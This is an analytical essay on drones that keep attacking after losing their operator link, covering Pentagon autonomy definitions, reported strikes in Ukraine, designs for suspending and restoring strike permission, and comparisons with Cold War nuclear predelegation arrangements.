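# Weapons That Strike Without a Live Link, and the Operators Who Might Refuse

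## Uncrewed weapons, their operators and the argument about refusal

An uncrewed weapon is an armed aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with nobody aboard. Most have an operator who controls or supervises them from a distance, usually by radio. Because an enemy can disrupt the radio, armies increasingly want weapons that can finish an attack after losing contact with the operator. Such weapons also remove a late chance for someone to call off the strike, which a ruler who doubts the operators' loyalty might see as an advantage. Whether they really offer a way around disobedient operators depends partly on engineering and partly on how soldiers and rulers behave.

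The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes the technology in use during a 2025 attack on Borysivka, an occupied Ukrainian village on the Russian border. A Ukrainian pilot known as Lipa was ordered to hit some abandoned warehouses where a Russian drone team seemed to have moved in. Another pilot had already sent two ordinary quadcopters, but Russian jammers had stopped both. Lipa flew a Bumblebee, whose software can steer the last part of an attack. His navigator, Bober, compared the camera picture with a digital map and agreed that they had the right building. Lipa flipped a switch, the software took over the steering, and the drone dived. It lost its signal on the way down but kept tracking the building, correcting its heading and speed. It exploded against an outer wall, and nobody knows whether it hurt anyone.

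Three drones went after the same target and lost contact, and what each did next depended on how people had built and set it. A weapon's lost-link behaviour is what it has instructions to do when its connection fails. An ordinary quadcopter tends to crash. The Bumblebee had fallback autonomy, a lost-link behaviour that lets a weapon strike without further human input. A second Ukrainian drone was filming the building, so if a child had walked up to the wall in those last seconds, the crew might well have seen it on the video, but their commands would not have reached the Bumblebee.

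### What the operator does and what the link carries

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the US Army Cyber Institute explains in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that nearly all uncrewed systems need a human to fly the machine, navigate, work the camera and the weapon, and steer the final approach. The pilot of a first-person-view drone, for example, wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and guides the drone into the target with a hand-held controller. Crews often split the work, as Lipa and Bober did, with one person flying and another checking the target. At the other extreme, an operator may do little except watch and be ready to step in.

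All of this depends on a live link, meaning a working connection that carries video and flight data from the weapon to the operator and carries commands back, including the command to stop. The operator needs the command channel to stop a strike that has gone wrong, and may not notice the problem without the video.

When both streams are intact, a person can still intervene just before impact. The New York Times watched a Ukrainian company test its attack software on a moving car. The test pilot, Janusz, marked the car on his screen, took his hands off the controller and let an unarmed drone dive on its own. When it had almost reached the windshield, he switched back to manual control and turned it away. On the next pass, he turned it away so late that the driver's two-way radio picked up the whine of the engines.

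Jamming disrupts a radio link with interference so that commands or video no longer get through. The drone's receiver has to pick a faint signal out of background noise, and a jammer raises the noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with distance, and a drone closing on a defended target is moving away from its operator and toward the jammer. The link is therefore often at its worst in the last stretch of the flight, when the operator gets the closest look at the target.

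Jamming spread in Ukraine because small drones became so deadly. Corbett cites reports that the drones account for two-thirds of Russia's daily losses. Both armies put jammers around command bunkers and artillery positions, then mounted them on tanks, rocket launchers and air-defence vehicles. Hills and the curve of the Earth also cut drones' links to their operators at longer range.

Engineers found two main ways around radio interference. One is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone. Radio interference does not affect the cable, so the operator stays connected throughout the attack. Treetops near the front are now draped with these cables. The other is to let software finish the attack, which makes the connection unnecessary. By the end of 2025, a single Ukrainian company, NORDA Dynamics, had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 add-on modules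 for this purpose.

### Who selects the target

Whether a weapon that works without its operator counts as "autonomous" depends on the definition, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that governments have not agreed on one for international use. The most influential definitions come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sorts weapons as follows.

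| Class | Who selects the target | Must an operator be able to stop the weapon after activation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | The definition does not require it |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Yes, before "unacceptable levels of damage occur" |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | The definition does not require it |

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Within that limit, it may find and track possible targets, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself to the target. "Fire and forget" missiles belong to this class. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can pick its own targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator." Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that an operator can override.

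Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on whether a person or the weapon chooses the target, not on whether anyone can stop it afterwards. The Bumblebee at Borysivka was semi-autonomous by this test because Lipa and Bober had picked the building, even though nobody could call it back once the signal was lost. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets, but a person can intervene as long as they still have a connection to it.

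In a more recent strike, the weapon probably chose its own target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. According to The Insider, relaying a New York Times investigation, operators sent the drone toward the gas station, and its software then chose a target there during the final stretch of the flight. Its makers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and blew up short of its target. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) attributes the account to Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths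 Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop, meaning that nobody approved the particular target. A year earlier, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) had described drones with machine-learning features as still needing an operator for jobs such as identifying a target.

The word "probably" is there because people did choose the gas station. Under the directive, a "specific target group" must be a discrete set, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general type of target. "The propane tanks at this gas station" might therefore qualify, though "propane tanks" would not. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, raises the same difficulty with a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier, only for the tanks to scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt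 for single tanks in the area, it is no longer clear that a human selected those targets, and the Pentagon has not explained how tightly an operator must define the group.

Tan also shows that the same hardware can fall into different classes depending on how an army uses it. The American firm Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive has said that the operator makes the final decision on each target. In practice, the Altius reportedly operates as a semi-autonomous weapon.

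The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from an extra round of senior approval only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. A drone that leaves target selection to its operator while connected, but selects targets itself once the link fails, therefore does not qualify for this exemption. A drone that only completes an attack on a target its operator has already chosen does qualify, although both drones have fallback autonomy and the operator cannot intervene in either strike after the link fails.

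The American definitions may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command". The deadline fell in early September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, but no new version appears to be public.

### The argument

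Predelegation is advance permission to use force if nobody can reach the people who would normally decide. The permission can go to a junior officer or, with fallback autonomy, be built into a machine's settings.

Militaries are used to deciding on the use of force well before a weapon strikes. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, gives the example of a future air-to-air missile used where communications do not work. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and its software then looks for an aircraft to hit. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the human judgment lies in the authorisation and the launch, and that an accountable person has made both decisions. The argument about refusal, which has six premises, concerns what disappears when those are the last decisions anyone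 can make.

1. **A live link lets a person decline until late in a mission.** While the operator can see the target and send commands, a launch is not yet a final decision. The operator, or a commander watching the same video, can still send a recall, a command that stops a weapon already on its way.
2. **Fallback autonomy treats that person's silence as permission.** When the link is down, no command arrives from an operator who wants the strike to continue, and none arrives from an operator who is frantically trying to abort it. The weapon strikes in both cases.
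3. **The ability to decline is worth keeping.** An operator might see that the target is the wrong one, or that civilians have come into view, or might conclude that the order was a crime from the start.
4. **People so placed refuse often enough to matter.** Refusal here means a deliberate decision by someone in the chain of command not to carry out, or to stop, an ordered strike. A jammed signal or a missed shot is something else. If operators almost never refuse, fallback autonomy takes away a power that hardly anyone uses.
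5. **Rulers who fear refusal would therefore favour the design.** A government that expects some of its operators to balk has a reason to want weapons that need them for less of the mission. It need not admit to that reason, since jamming supplies a respectable one.
6. **This holds when the targets are the ruler's own people.** Soldiers may be least willing to fire on their fellow citizens, and a ruler facing an uprising may have the most to lose if they will not.

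The fifth premise is the first to concern intent. The first four concern the effect of the design, and their truth doesn't depend on an army's motives for buying it. A democracy that wanted only to beat Russian jammers could remove operators' chance to refuse without intending to.

Several people have made parts of this case. Humanitarian groups and many technologists have long held that a person should keep the power to abort an individual strike, The New York Times reports. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the provisions on autonomous weapons in a US defence bill, came close to the third premise when she said that "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm", as quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Human Rights Watch argued in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* that fully autonomous weapons would suit autocrats, because even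 hardened troops may turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people. The scholar Heather Roff has also written about rulers and such weapons.

Few authors seem to have connected the loss of a control link with the question of political obedience. Corbett, writing for the Modern War Institute, proposes loading a drone with a commander's key tasks before launch, so that it can revert to them once jamming has isolated it. The operator in his scenario is unavailable, and he does not discuss an operator who is unwilling. The articles by Tan and Horowitz do not either. Human Rights Watch was worried about weapons that need no operator's approval at any stage. Neither discussion covers a weapon that a possibly reluctant operator controls for most of its flight, but not after the signal drops.

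## What a weapon may do after it loses contact

The argument's first premise is that a live link lets a person refuse to strike even late in a mission. If the link fails partway, what the weapon does next depends on its lost-link behaviour. An imaginary flight shows how the five main kinds differ. A drone takes off, and at minute 10 its operator, watching video from a second drone, selects a parked truck as the target. At minute 25 a jammer cuts the operator's link to the attacking drone, which is due to hit the truck at minute 40. The list begins with the behaviour that leaves the least to the machine.

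1. **Return or land.** The drone turns back or comes down at minute 25 without attacking. Nobody needs to stop the strike, because it will not happen unless someone orders a new one.
2. **Wait for the link.** The drone circles until contact returns. If that happens at minute 32, the truck is still fifteen minutes away, so the operator can look again and call off the strike at any point up to minute 47, as long as the link holds. A drone cannot circle forever, though, and it needs a further instruction for when its battery runs low. If that instruction is to attack, waiting has only postponed the strike.
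3. **Abort or self-destruct.** The drone gives up the attack for good at minute 25 and may blow itself up. The truck is safe, but the operator cannot stop the explosion or check who is underneath.
4. **Finish the attack.** The drone flies on and hits the truck at minute 40. The operator judged this target and could have stopped the strike until minute 25. If a bus pulls up beside the truck at minute 35, the operator may see it through the second drone but can do nothing about it.
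5. **Search and attack.** The drone looks through an area for a type of target, in this case trucks, and attacks one that it finds. The operator could again have stopped it until minute 25. But if the first truck drives off at minute 30, the drone may hit another truck that no person has ever looked at.

The last two are forms of fallback autonomy. With a working link, the operator would have had thirty minutes after selecting the truck to change their mind. Both forms cut that to fifteen, but they differ in what the operator had a chance to refuse. In either case, an operator who objects to the whole mission can call it off before minute 25, but one who would object only on seeing a particular vehicle, perhaps because there are children in the back, can't refuse a strike on a truck that the drone first finds at minute 38.

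### How much time a link really gives

Operators of small drones near the front usually lose only the last seconds of control. Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, describes the conditions there in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). A Ukrainian commander puts the "kill zone" at roughly 25 kilometres deep on each side of the line, and jamming inside it routinely cuts operators' links. The operator's part in an attack often ends when the software locks on to the target, hundreds of metres short of impact. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in about eleven seconds. An alert pilot who still had control could use those seconds to turn away from a child who has run into the road, but would hardly have time to reconsider an order.

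On a longer flight, the operator has more time to reconsider the strike, so losing the link matters more. The Hornet, an American-made fixed-wing attack drone that Ukraine uses in large numbers, can fly more than 200 kilometres and connects to its operator through the Starlink satellite network. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment and a former drone operator, explains in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) that the signal can drop out when the aircraft manoeuvres sharply or dives steeply. The link can therefore fail during the attack even without enemy interference. An army that set every Hornet to abort at the first loss of signal would needlessly abandon some attacks, so it has an ordinary reason to prefer a drone that completes the strike.

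A working link does not guarantee that anyone is paying attention, either. Carey reports that operators face more engagements than they can meaningfully review, and argues that someone who approves machine-generated targets in seconds is not exercising judgment. Their workload is likely to grow. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian firm Frontline Robotics told reporters that autonomous functions also allow one operator to control more drones at once, which helps a country with fewer soldiers than its enemy. The first premise is true of an operator watching one drone, but it becomes much weaker when the same person has to watch ten.

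### Weapons that finish an attack

Jammed drones have traditionally stayed at the cautious end of the scale. Space War's *DARPA seeks tech solutions to create autonomous capabilities for commercial drones* (2023) describes them as aborting the mission, returning to their starting point or crashing. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set up an 18-month programme called Rapid Experimental Missionized Autonomy (REMA) to let many makes of small drone continue a "predefined mission" after losing their operators. The programme aimed to deliver new mission software every month. The mission might be to take photographs or to attack something, so a REMA drone's place on the scale depends on what its users have told it to do.

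The same goes for an earlier DARPA programme, Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), which worked on groups of uncrewed aircraft. In tests in Arizona in 2018, the aircraft began under a mission commander's supervision and, when communications failed, kept to the mission plan without live human direction. This established that a group of aircraft could carry on with a job, but not that they should choose targets nobody had approved.

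The Switchblade 600 is an American loitering munition, a drone that can circle over an area before diving on a target and destroying itself. According to Tan's article for Just Security, earlier versions could pursue a target that a person had selected, even after losing their data connection, but operators flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive.

Operation Spiderweb is a harder case because accounts of it disagree. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched roughly 100 small drones at Russian airbases in several time zones, having smuggled them close to their targets in wooden containers. According to a Business Insider headline reproduced by the Institute for the Study of War, Ukraine said the drones used AI "to find and strike their targets when they lost signal", which sounds as if they searched for targets. But Tan writes that operators selected the final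 target groups on their screens, and that the software could adjust a drone's path and rank targets after the signal was lost. 24 Канал likewise describes drones that lost their signal, followed a programmed route and struck designated targets. In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), Burak Oktenli, a researcher in Washington who writes on the control of autonomous systems, says that each drone reportedly had its own pilot and calls the operation a feat of coordination rather than autonomy.

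These accounts are mostly compatible. Each drone could have had a pilot, with software ready to take over if the signal failed. People seem to have picked the aircraft or groups of aircraft in advance, so Spiderweb fits best among the weapons that finish an attack. How much the software did is less certain, and neither Tan nor Oktenli says how many drones lost contact.

Completing an attack after losing contact has since become routine. Trench Art dates the first large-scale use of AI targeting on short-range explosive quadcopters to 2025, and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. Zhluktenko says a significant share of modern Ukrainian drones now have a target lock. The operator finds and marks an object, and the drone tracks it and completes the attack even if it loses both the video and command links. The Hornet has this function, as do the LITAVR, made by the Ukrainian firm F-Drones,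 and drones fitted with the TFL-1, an add-on from another Ukrainian firm, The Fourth Law. Zhluktenko does not regard these as fully autonomous weapons, because a person still makes the final choice of target.

### Weapons that search for a target

The Israeli Harpy, the oldest weapon on this list, leaves the most to the machine. It has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and Tan considers it arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The Harpy searches for targets as part of its normal operation, not just when a link fails. But it searches only for transmitting radars, whose signals make them easier to identify than a military truck, which can look much like a farmer's.

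A 2021 United Nations report on the Libyan civil war described the Libyan government's use of the Turkish Kargu-2 against supply convoys and retreating fighters, with no data connection between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the weapon had been fully autonomous. STM, the manufacturer, disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes. The missing connection does not settle the dispute, because the Kargu-2 could have been finishing an attack on a convoy an operator had already picked or searching for any convoy to attack. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* says that the Kargu-2 and the Israeli Harop can stay above an area and engage targets once preset conditions are met. This shows that the Kargu-2 can search for targets, but not whether it did so in Libya.

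Russia's V2U drone is another disputed case. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but it also calls the V2U "fully autonomous". Part of the problem is the paper's demanding standard for end-to-end autonomy, under which a user gives the machine a goal and the machine plans its own route, finds the target and chooses how to strike. A drone can fall short of that standard and still attack someone no operator has selected. If the Ukrainian account is right, the V2U belongs with the weapons that search, but much of the evidence for that comes from the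 intelligence service of a country at war with Russia.

The most extreme claim concerns Ukraine's own drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, in which ten drones in "Terminator mode" reportedly searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no human input in the final decision. The drones flew without a link by design, not because of jamming. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. "Everything it sees will be killed," he told New Scientist, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. If his account is accurate, the last human decision about who would die was the choice of area. He also said that there was no video to watch and that his company had not repeated the test.

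In the July 2026 strike on the Zaporizhzhia gas station, Russian operators chose the place and the software probably chose the object, so the strike lies somewhere between finishing and searching. The Insider's report of the attack shows a computing module from a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), Ukrainian investigators also examined the remains of drones from several other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI make the final choice of target.

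Western armies have been experimenting too. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone chose and bombed a target using a map people had drawn. A map like that limits where the drone may look, but it doesn't ensure that a person sees what the drone finds there.

Most of the disputes are about this last kind of behaviour, perhaps because it can leave so little evidence. Gerald Mako points out in his Small Wars Journal article that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. If nobody was watching, investigators may have only the wreckage and the maker's word.

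### What the software can do and what the unit allows

Even someone who knows one of the newest weapons well may not be able to place it on the scale. A defence source said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Fifteen months earlier, the Institute for the Study of War had found that neither side was yet using AI drones in large numbers.

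"Guidance and targeting" could mean that the software followed a truck an operator had marked, or that it found the truck itself. The Hornet may be able to do both. The Azov corps of Ukraine's National Guard uses Hornets and a similar drone called the Darts. An officer in the corps said in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* that a drone flying autonomously can recognise a type of target and attack it without the operator. The corps does not normally allow this. Its policy is that the operator decides whether to strike, because it does not want to rely too heavily on AI.

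The officer's account fits with what Zhluktenko says about operators choosing the targets. It also means that one unit's Hornet might only finish an attack, while an identical Hornet in another unit searches for a target. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's Defence Ministry, AI in its longer-range drones can identify targets in the last phase of flight, so the capability is not confined to one corps. For now, a person stays in charge of the choice in large part because of policy. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, but that officials have been discussing with defence companies how far to relax the rules, which could happen without any visible change to the drones.

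An army could also let a drone search without letting it strike. In Corbett's scenario for the Modern War Institute, drones that have lost contact visit a list of areas in order and look for particular enemy equipment. If a drone finds any, it flies back toward the place where it lost the link, and on toward its operator if necessary, until it can report the location and receive new instructions. The drone does nearly everything that a searching weapon does, but a person hears about the target before anyone attacks it. The target may leave during this delay.

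### Getting permission back

The imaginary flight had one clean break in the link at minute 25, but real links cut in and out, and a weapon that has correctly stopped itself from attacking may briefly regain a good signal a few minutes later. Oktenli addresses this problem in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute with the idea of a "permission state", the set of actions that a weapon's software may carry out without fresh human input. The set might at first include navigating, tracking a target and attacking it, then shrink to navigating and tracking if the weapon's sensors become unreliable or its estimate of its position becomes uncertain.

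Under Oktenli's rule, a weapon's permissions shrink at once when the evidence behind them gets worse, and return only slowly when it improves. One clean picture after thirty seconds of corrupted ones does not show that the cameras are working again. The clean picture might be a fluke, or the enemy might have arranged it.

There is also a more mechanical reason to make a permission harder to restore than to remove. If the same threshold does both, a weapon whose evidence hovers around it will keep switching between being allowed to attack and not being allowed to. Oktenli calls this "permission flapping". Engineers avoid a similar problem in thermostats by leaving a gap between the two settings. The heating might come on at 19 degrees and go off at 21, so that a tiny change in temperature does not keep switching it on and off. For a weapon, restoring permission could require a period of steadily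 good evidence, confirmation from an independent source, new input from the operator, or some combination of these.

An enemy could exploit a weapon that lacks such a gap. If a single good reading restored full permission, the enemy could influence when the weapon was free to attack by choosing when to stop interfering, perhaps while a decoy was in view. Occasional bursts of interference can also use less energy than continuous jamming and be harder to locate.

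Suppose the drone in the 40-minute flight suspends its attack at minute 25, and the link returns for two seconds at minute 33. Software that treats recovery as the reverse of failure would restore permission to attack, although the operator had barely seen a picture and had no time to judge it. Under Oktenli's rule, the drone would keep flying and tracking but could not attack until it had better evidence. Oktenli also wants each restored permission tied to the evidence that justified it. If the drone lost track of the truck and then picked up a similar one, the approval given at minute 10 would not carry over. Without that condition, a weapon meant only to finish an attack could hit a target nobody had chosen, which is the main danger of a weapon that searches.

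A drone that may not attack can still be useful. Oktenli suggests deciding before the mission what it may go on doing, such as tracking the target, relaying data or returning to a set place. This also partly answers the worry that caution rewards jamming. Similarly, under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits of time and place is supposed to end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Oktenli would have testers jam a weapon and record how its permissions change from moment to moment, including whether they come back too early.

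None of this rules out fallback autonomy. Oktenli expects a short-range defence against a mass attack to need a different recovery rule from a loitering munition near civilians, and allows that weapons might still attack some kinds of target relying on their own sensors. Contact with the operator is one condition designers can set for an attack, and if they leave it out, the weapon keeps all its permissions when it loses contact.

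## When silence counts as permission to strike

When the jammer starts at minute 25 of the imaginary flight, the drone heading for the truck stops receiving messages. The same thing would happen if a hill blocked the signal, the operator's radio broke or a shell hit the operator's dugout. More troublingly, it would also happen if the operator had a working radio but chose not to answer, or if a commander noticed the operator's reluctance and switched the radio off.

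Software can narrow down the causes of silence a little. If a link fails without a rise in radio noise, jamming probably isn't the cause. Many links also carry a heartbeat, a short automatic message sent about once a second to show that the connection works. If heartbeats keep arriving but commands don't, the link is fine and the operator is silent. If the heartbeats stop too, the software can't tell whether the operator has gone silent. Measuring radio noise doesn't reveal who is making it, and a commander could jam the army's own drone.

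### Two defaults

Because software can't reliably work out why nothing is arriving, designers have to settle in advance what silence will mean.

If silence means stop, the weapon needs a fresh "continue" message shortly before it strikes, and without one it turns back, waits or aborts the strike. Many trains similarly brake if the driver lets go of a handle. If silence means go, an earlier approval stands until a stop command arrives. The table shows what happens under each default when an operator approves a target and then decides to refuse.

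| How the operator refuses | State of the link | Silence means stop | Silence means go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays silent | Working | No strike | Strike |
| Stays silent | Lost | No strike | Strike |
| Sends a stop command | Working | No strike | No strike |
| Sends a stop command | Lost | No strike | Strike |

Some operators would probably find it easier to refuse by staying silent than by sending a stop command. A stop command is open disobedience, and the system may record it, while silence could be mistaken for hesitation or a bad connection. If the weapon won't strike without a reply, an operator could even pull out a cable and blame enemy jamming. But when silence counts as permission, the operator has to deliberately send a stop command, and it has to get through.

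A design can also mix the two defaults. A weapon might hold its fire if heartbeats arrive without a "continue" message, but attack if the heartbeats also stop. The operator could then refuse a strike by doing nothing while the link worked, but the same inaction would let the strike go ahead if the link then failed.

It also matters whether a stop command lasts. Suppose the operator calls off the attack on the truck at minute 20, and the jammer cuts the link at minute 25. A weapon that stores the stop as final will return. But if its software checks only the current state of the link, losing contact could restart the attack. Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, warned against "automatic reauthorization" when a link recovers, but his warning also applies here, when a link is lost.

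If a drone must stop whenever it loses its link, an enemy who knows the rule can protect itself by jamming constantly. Oktenli raises this objection and replies that the enemy is already attacking sensors and communications, and that keeping full authority on bad evidence "simply converts uncertainty into permission". That is a good answer when the drone's cameras or navigation have failed too, but a weaker one when the drone has lost only its radio and has a clear view of a correctly identified tank 300 metres ahead. Stopping then spares the tank, and an army that loses links every day will lose targets this way every day.

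Supporters of fallback autonomy might also object to the word "permission". Like Horowitz, they could say the human decision happens at launch, as it does when a gunner fires a shell. An article in War on the Rocks argues that calling humans "in the loop" implies continuous oversight that even existing conventional weapons do not have. On this view, the operator approved the strike on the truck at minute 10, and losing the link only prevents the operator from changing their mind.

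This fairly describes a launch by someone who knows there will be no second chance, but it fits less well when the operator expects to look again. A pilot might mark a building before being sure it is empty, since the mark is easy to withdraw while the link works. If the link then fails, the weapon acts on an approval that the pilot meant to be provisional. If the weapon searches for targets, it may hit something nobody has approved even provisionally. The second premise is therefore true of weapons whose operators were relying on a later chance to stop them, but it hardly applies to a missile that never offered that chance.

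### What nuclear states decided about silence

Governments with nuclear weapons have faced a version of this problem since the 1950s. They worried that an attack could destroy the capital and cut off messages to a bomber base or submarine, and that an enemy who expected this to paralyse the weapons might be tempted to launch such an attack.

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying difficulty the "always/never" dilemma. Nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never otherwise, but measures that help with one aim tend to hurt the other. Another article in War on the Rocks describes states moving "back and forth between delegative and assertive postures", sometimes handing authority down to commanders and sometimes pulling it back. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add that nuclear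 weapons need stricter civilian control than ordinary weapons do. Treating silence as permission for a drone to strike favours "always" over "never", and treating it as an order to stop does the reverse.

In May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised the US armed forces to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies that left no time, or no way, to get his decision. The detailed instructions appear in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001). They applied only in a major attack when the president was unavailable, and the authority lapsed as soon as anyone could reach him or a stand-in. Eisenhower went over the drafts himself because he did not want a commander to assume this authority "through accident or misinformation". He thought that giving such power to a local commander "would be getting pretty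 far out", and he meant only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions.

The US commander in Europe could also have used nuclear weapons if Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons. Feaver and Geers also describe a plan called Project Furtherance, which at one stage provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president "has been killed or cannot be found." That condition could have covered a president who was alive but away from a working telephone. In October 1968, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changing the plan so that the response could be limited to one of the two countries, and so that a conventional attack would not bring a nuclear response.

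Feaver and Geers point out a weakness in all such schemes. Predelegation has to work when nobody in Washington is answering, so the weapons cannot have locks that need a code from Washington. The commander must also be able to issue an order that all subordinates will accept as genuine. A commander who falsely claimed to have lost contact could therefore give an order that subordinates would struggle to tell from a lawful one. Feaver and Geers think this risk is tolerable only if commanders have complete integrity.

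A new British prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, to be read only if an attack has wiped out the government. According to Forces News, the letter is thought to give one of four instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or join the Americans or Australians. When asked about these options in July 2026, the Ministry of Defence said it held no information on them, according to tompashby's *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (2026).

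John Gower, a retired rear admiral who commanded two submarines and later oversaw nuclear command policy at the ministry, explains the procedure in *United Kingdom* (2019). The submarines carry everything the crew needs to launch, and their missiles have no locks that require a code from London. But a commander who suspects that the British government has been destroyed has to work through a long series of checks before opening the prime minister's letter. In 1983, a commander of one of the older Polaris submarines was entitled to open a different envelope after four hours without any naval transmissions from Britain. It held a letter from the head of the fleet setting out the conditions for opening the prime minister's.

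One of the modern checks is reportedly whether the submarine can pick up BBC Radio 4. WorldDAB's *Radio 4 broadcasts on Long Wave end on 27 June 2026* (2026) attributes the end of those broadcasts to ageing equipment and a dwindling audience. A crew listening only on long wave could have mistaken the shutdown for a sign that the country had been destroyed, which is a good reason to have other checks.

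The Soviet Perimeter system, at least by reputation, most resembles a machine that takes silence as permission. In November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) called this an exercise of a secret system that could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead or out of action. RAND also calls the "Dead Hand" an automated system, and examines how a false indication of attack might set it off.

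Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, gives a more cautious account in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). In peacetime, the Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to issue a preliminary command, which might authorise a reserve command post to order a launch later. The people there would then have to confirm nuclear explosions and establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. Perimeter could then send up special missiles that transmitted the launch order directly to the silos.

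In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode that they would switch on in a crisis and tell the enemy about. According to Podvig, Soviet documents show that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated this way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, although outsiders don't know how much freedom the operators of the reserve post had. West Hawaii Today (2012) describes the visits of Valery Yarynich, a Soviet command-and-control expert, to Perimeter's deep spherical bunkers, where a handful of duty officers might have had to decide whether to retaliate. They never faced that decision, but they might have held back, as Stanislav Petrov and Vasily Arkhipov did in other Cold War crises.

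Podvig's account is more persuasive because it draws on Soviet documents about the automatic mode itself. In his account, Perimeter's missiles would have bypassed every intermediate level of command, presumably so that the order could survive an attack. Officers at those levels would therefore have had no chance to object.

Silence alone was not enough to start a launch in any of these three arrangements. The Americans also required an attack, the British required a long investigation and a letter, and the Soviets required a preliminary command and nuclear explosions. Even then, so far as anyone knows, a person would have had to decide. A drone with fallback autonomy also needs more than silence, since somebody must have launched it and perhaps marked a target. But once it is in the air, a lost link can be the only remaining condition for a strike, with no person making the final decision.

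### Where the comparison fails

The most obvious difference is scale. A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people, so it made sense for Soviet designers to aim to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision. No army would accept the delay and expense of such precautions for a drone attacking a truck.

There is also less pressure to treat silence as permission for a drone strike than for a nuclear one. An army whose drone turns back can generally send another, though it may arrive too late to help soldiers whom the target is about to shell. Feaver and Geers make a similar point about cyberattacks. American leaders accepted the risks of nuclear predelegation because the alternative might have been to lose a nuclear war without being able to respond. Cyberattacks are more common and usually less terrible, so the case for taking those risks is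 harder to make.

Frequency also matters. Drones near the front lose their links every day, whereas no government has ever launched a nuclear weapon because its leaders fell silent. Even if only one in a thousand of Ukraine's Hornets went on to hit something its operator was trying to spare, there would be ten such strikes for every 10,000 drones.

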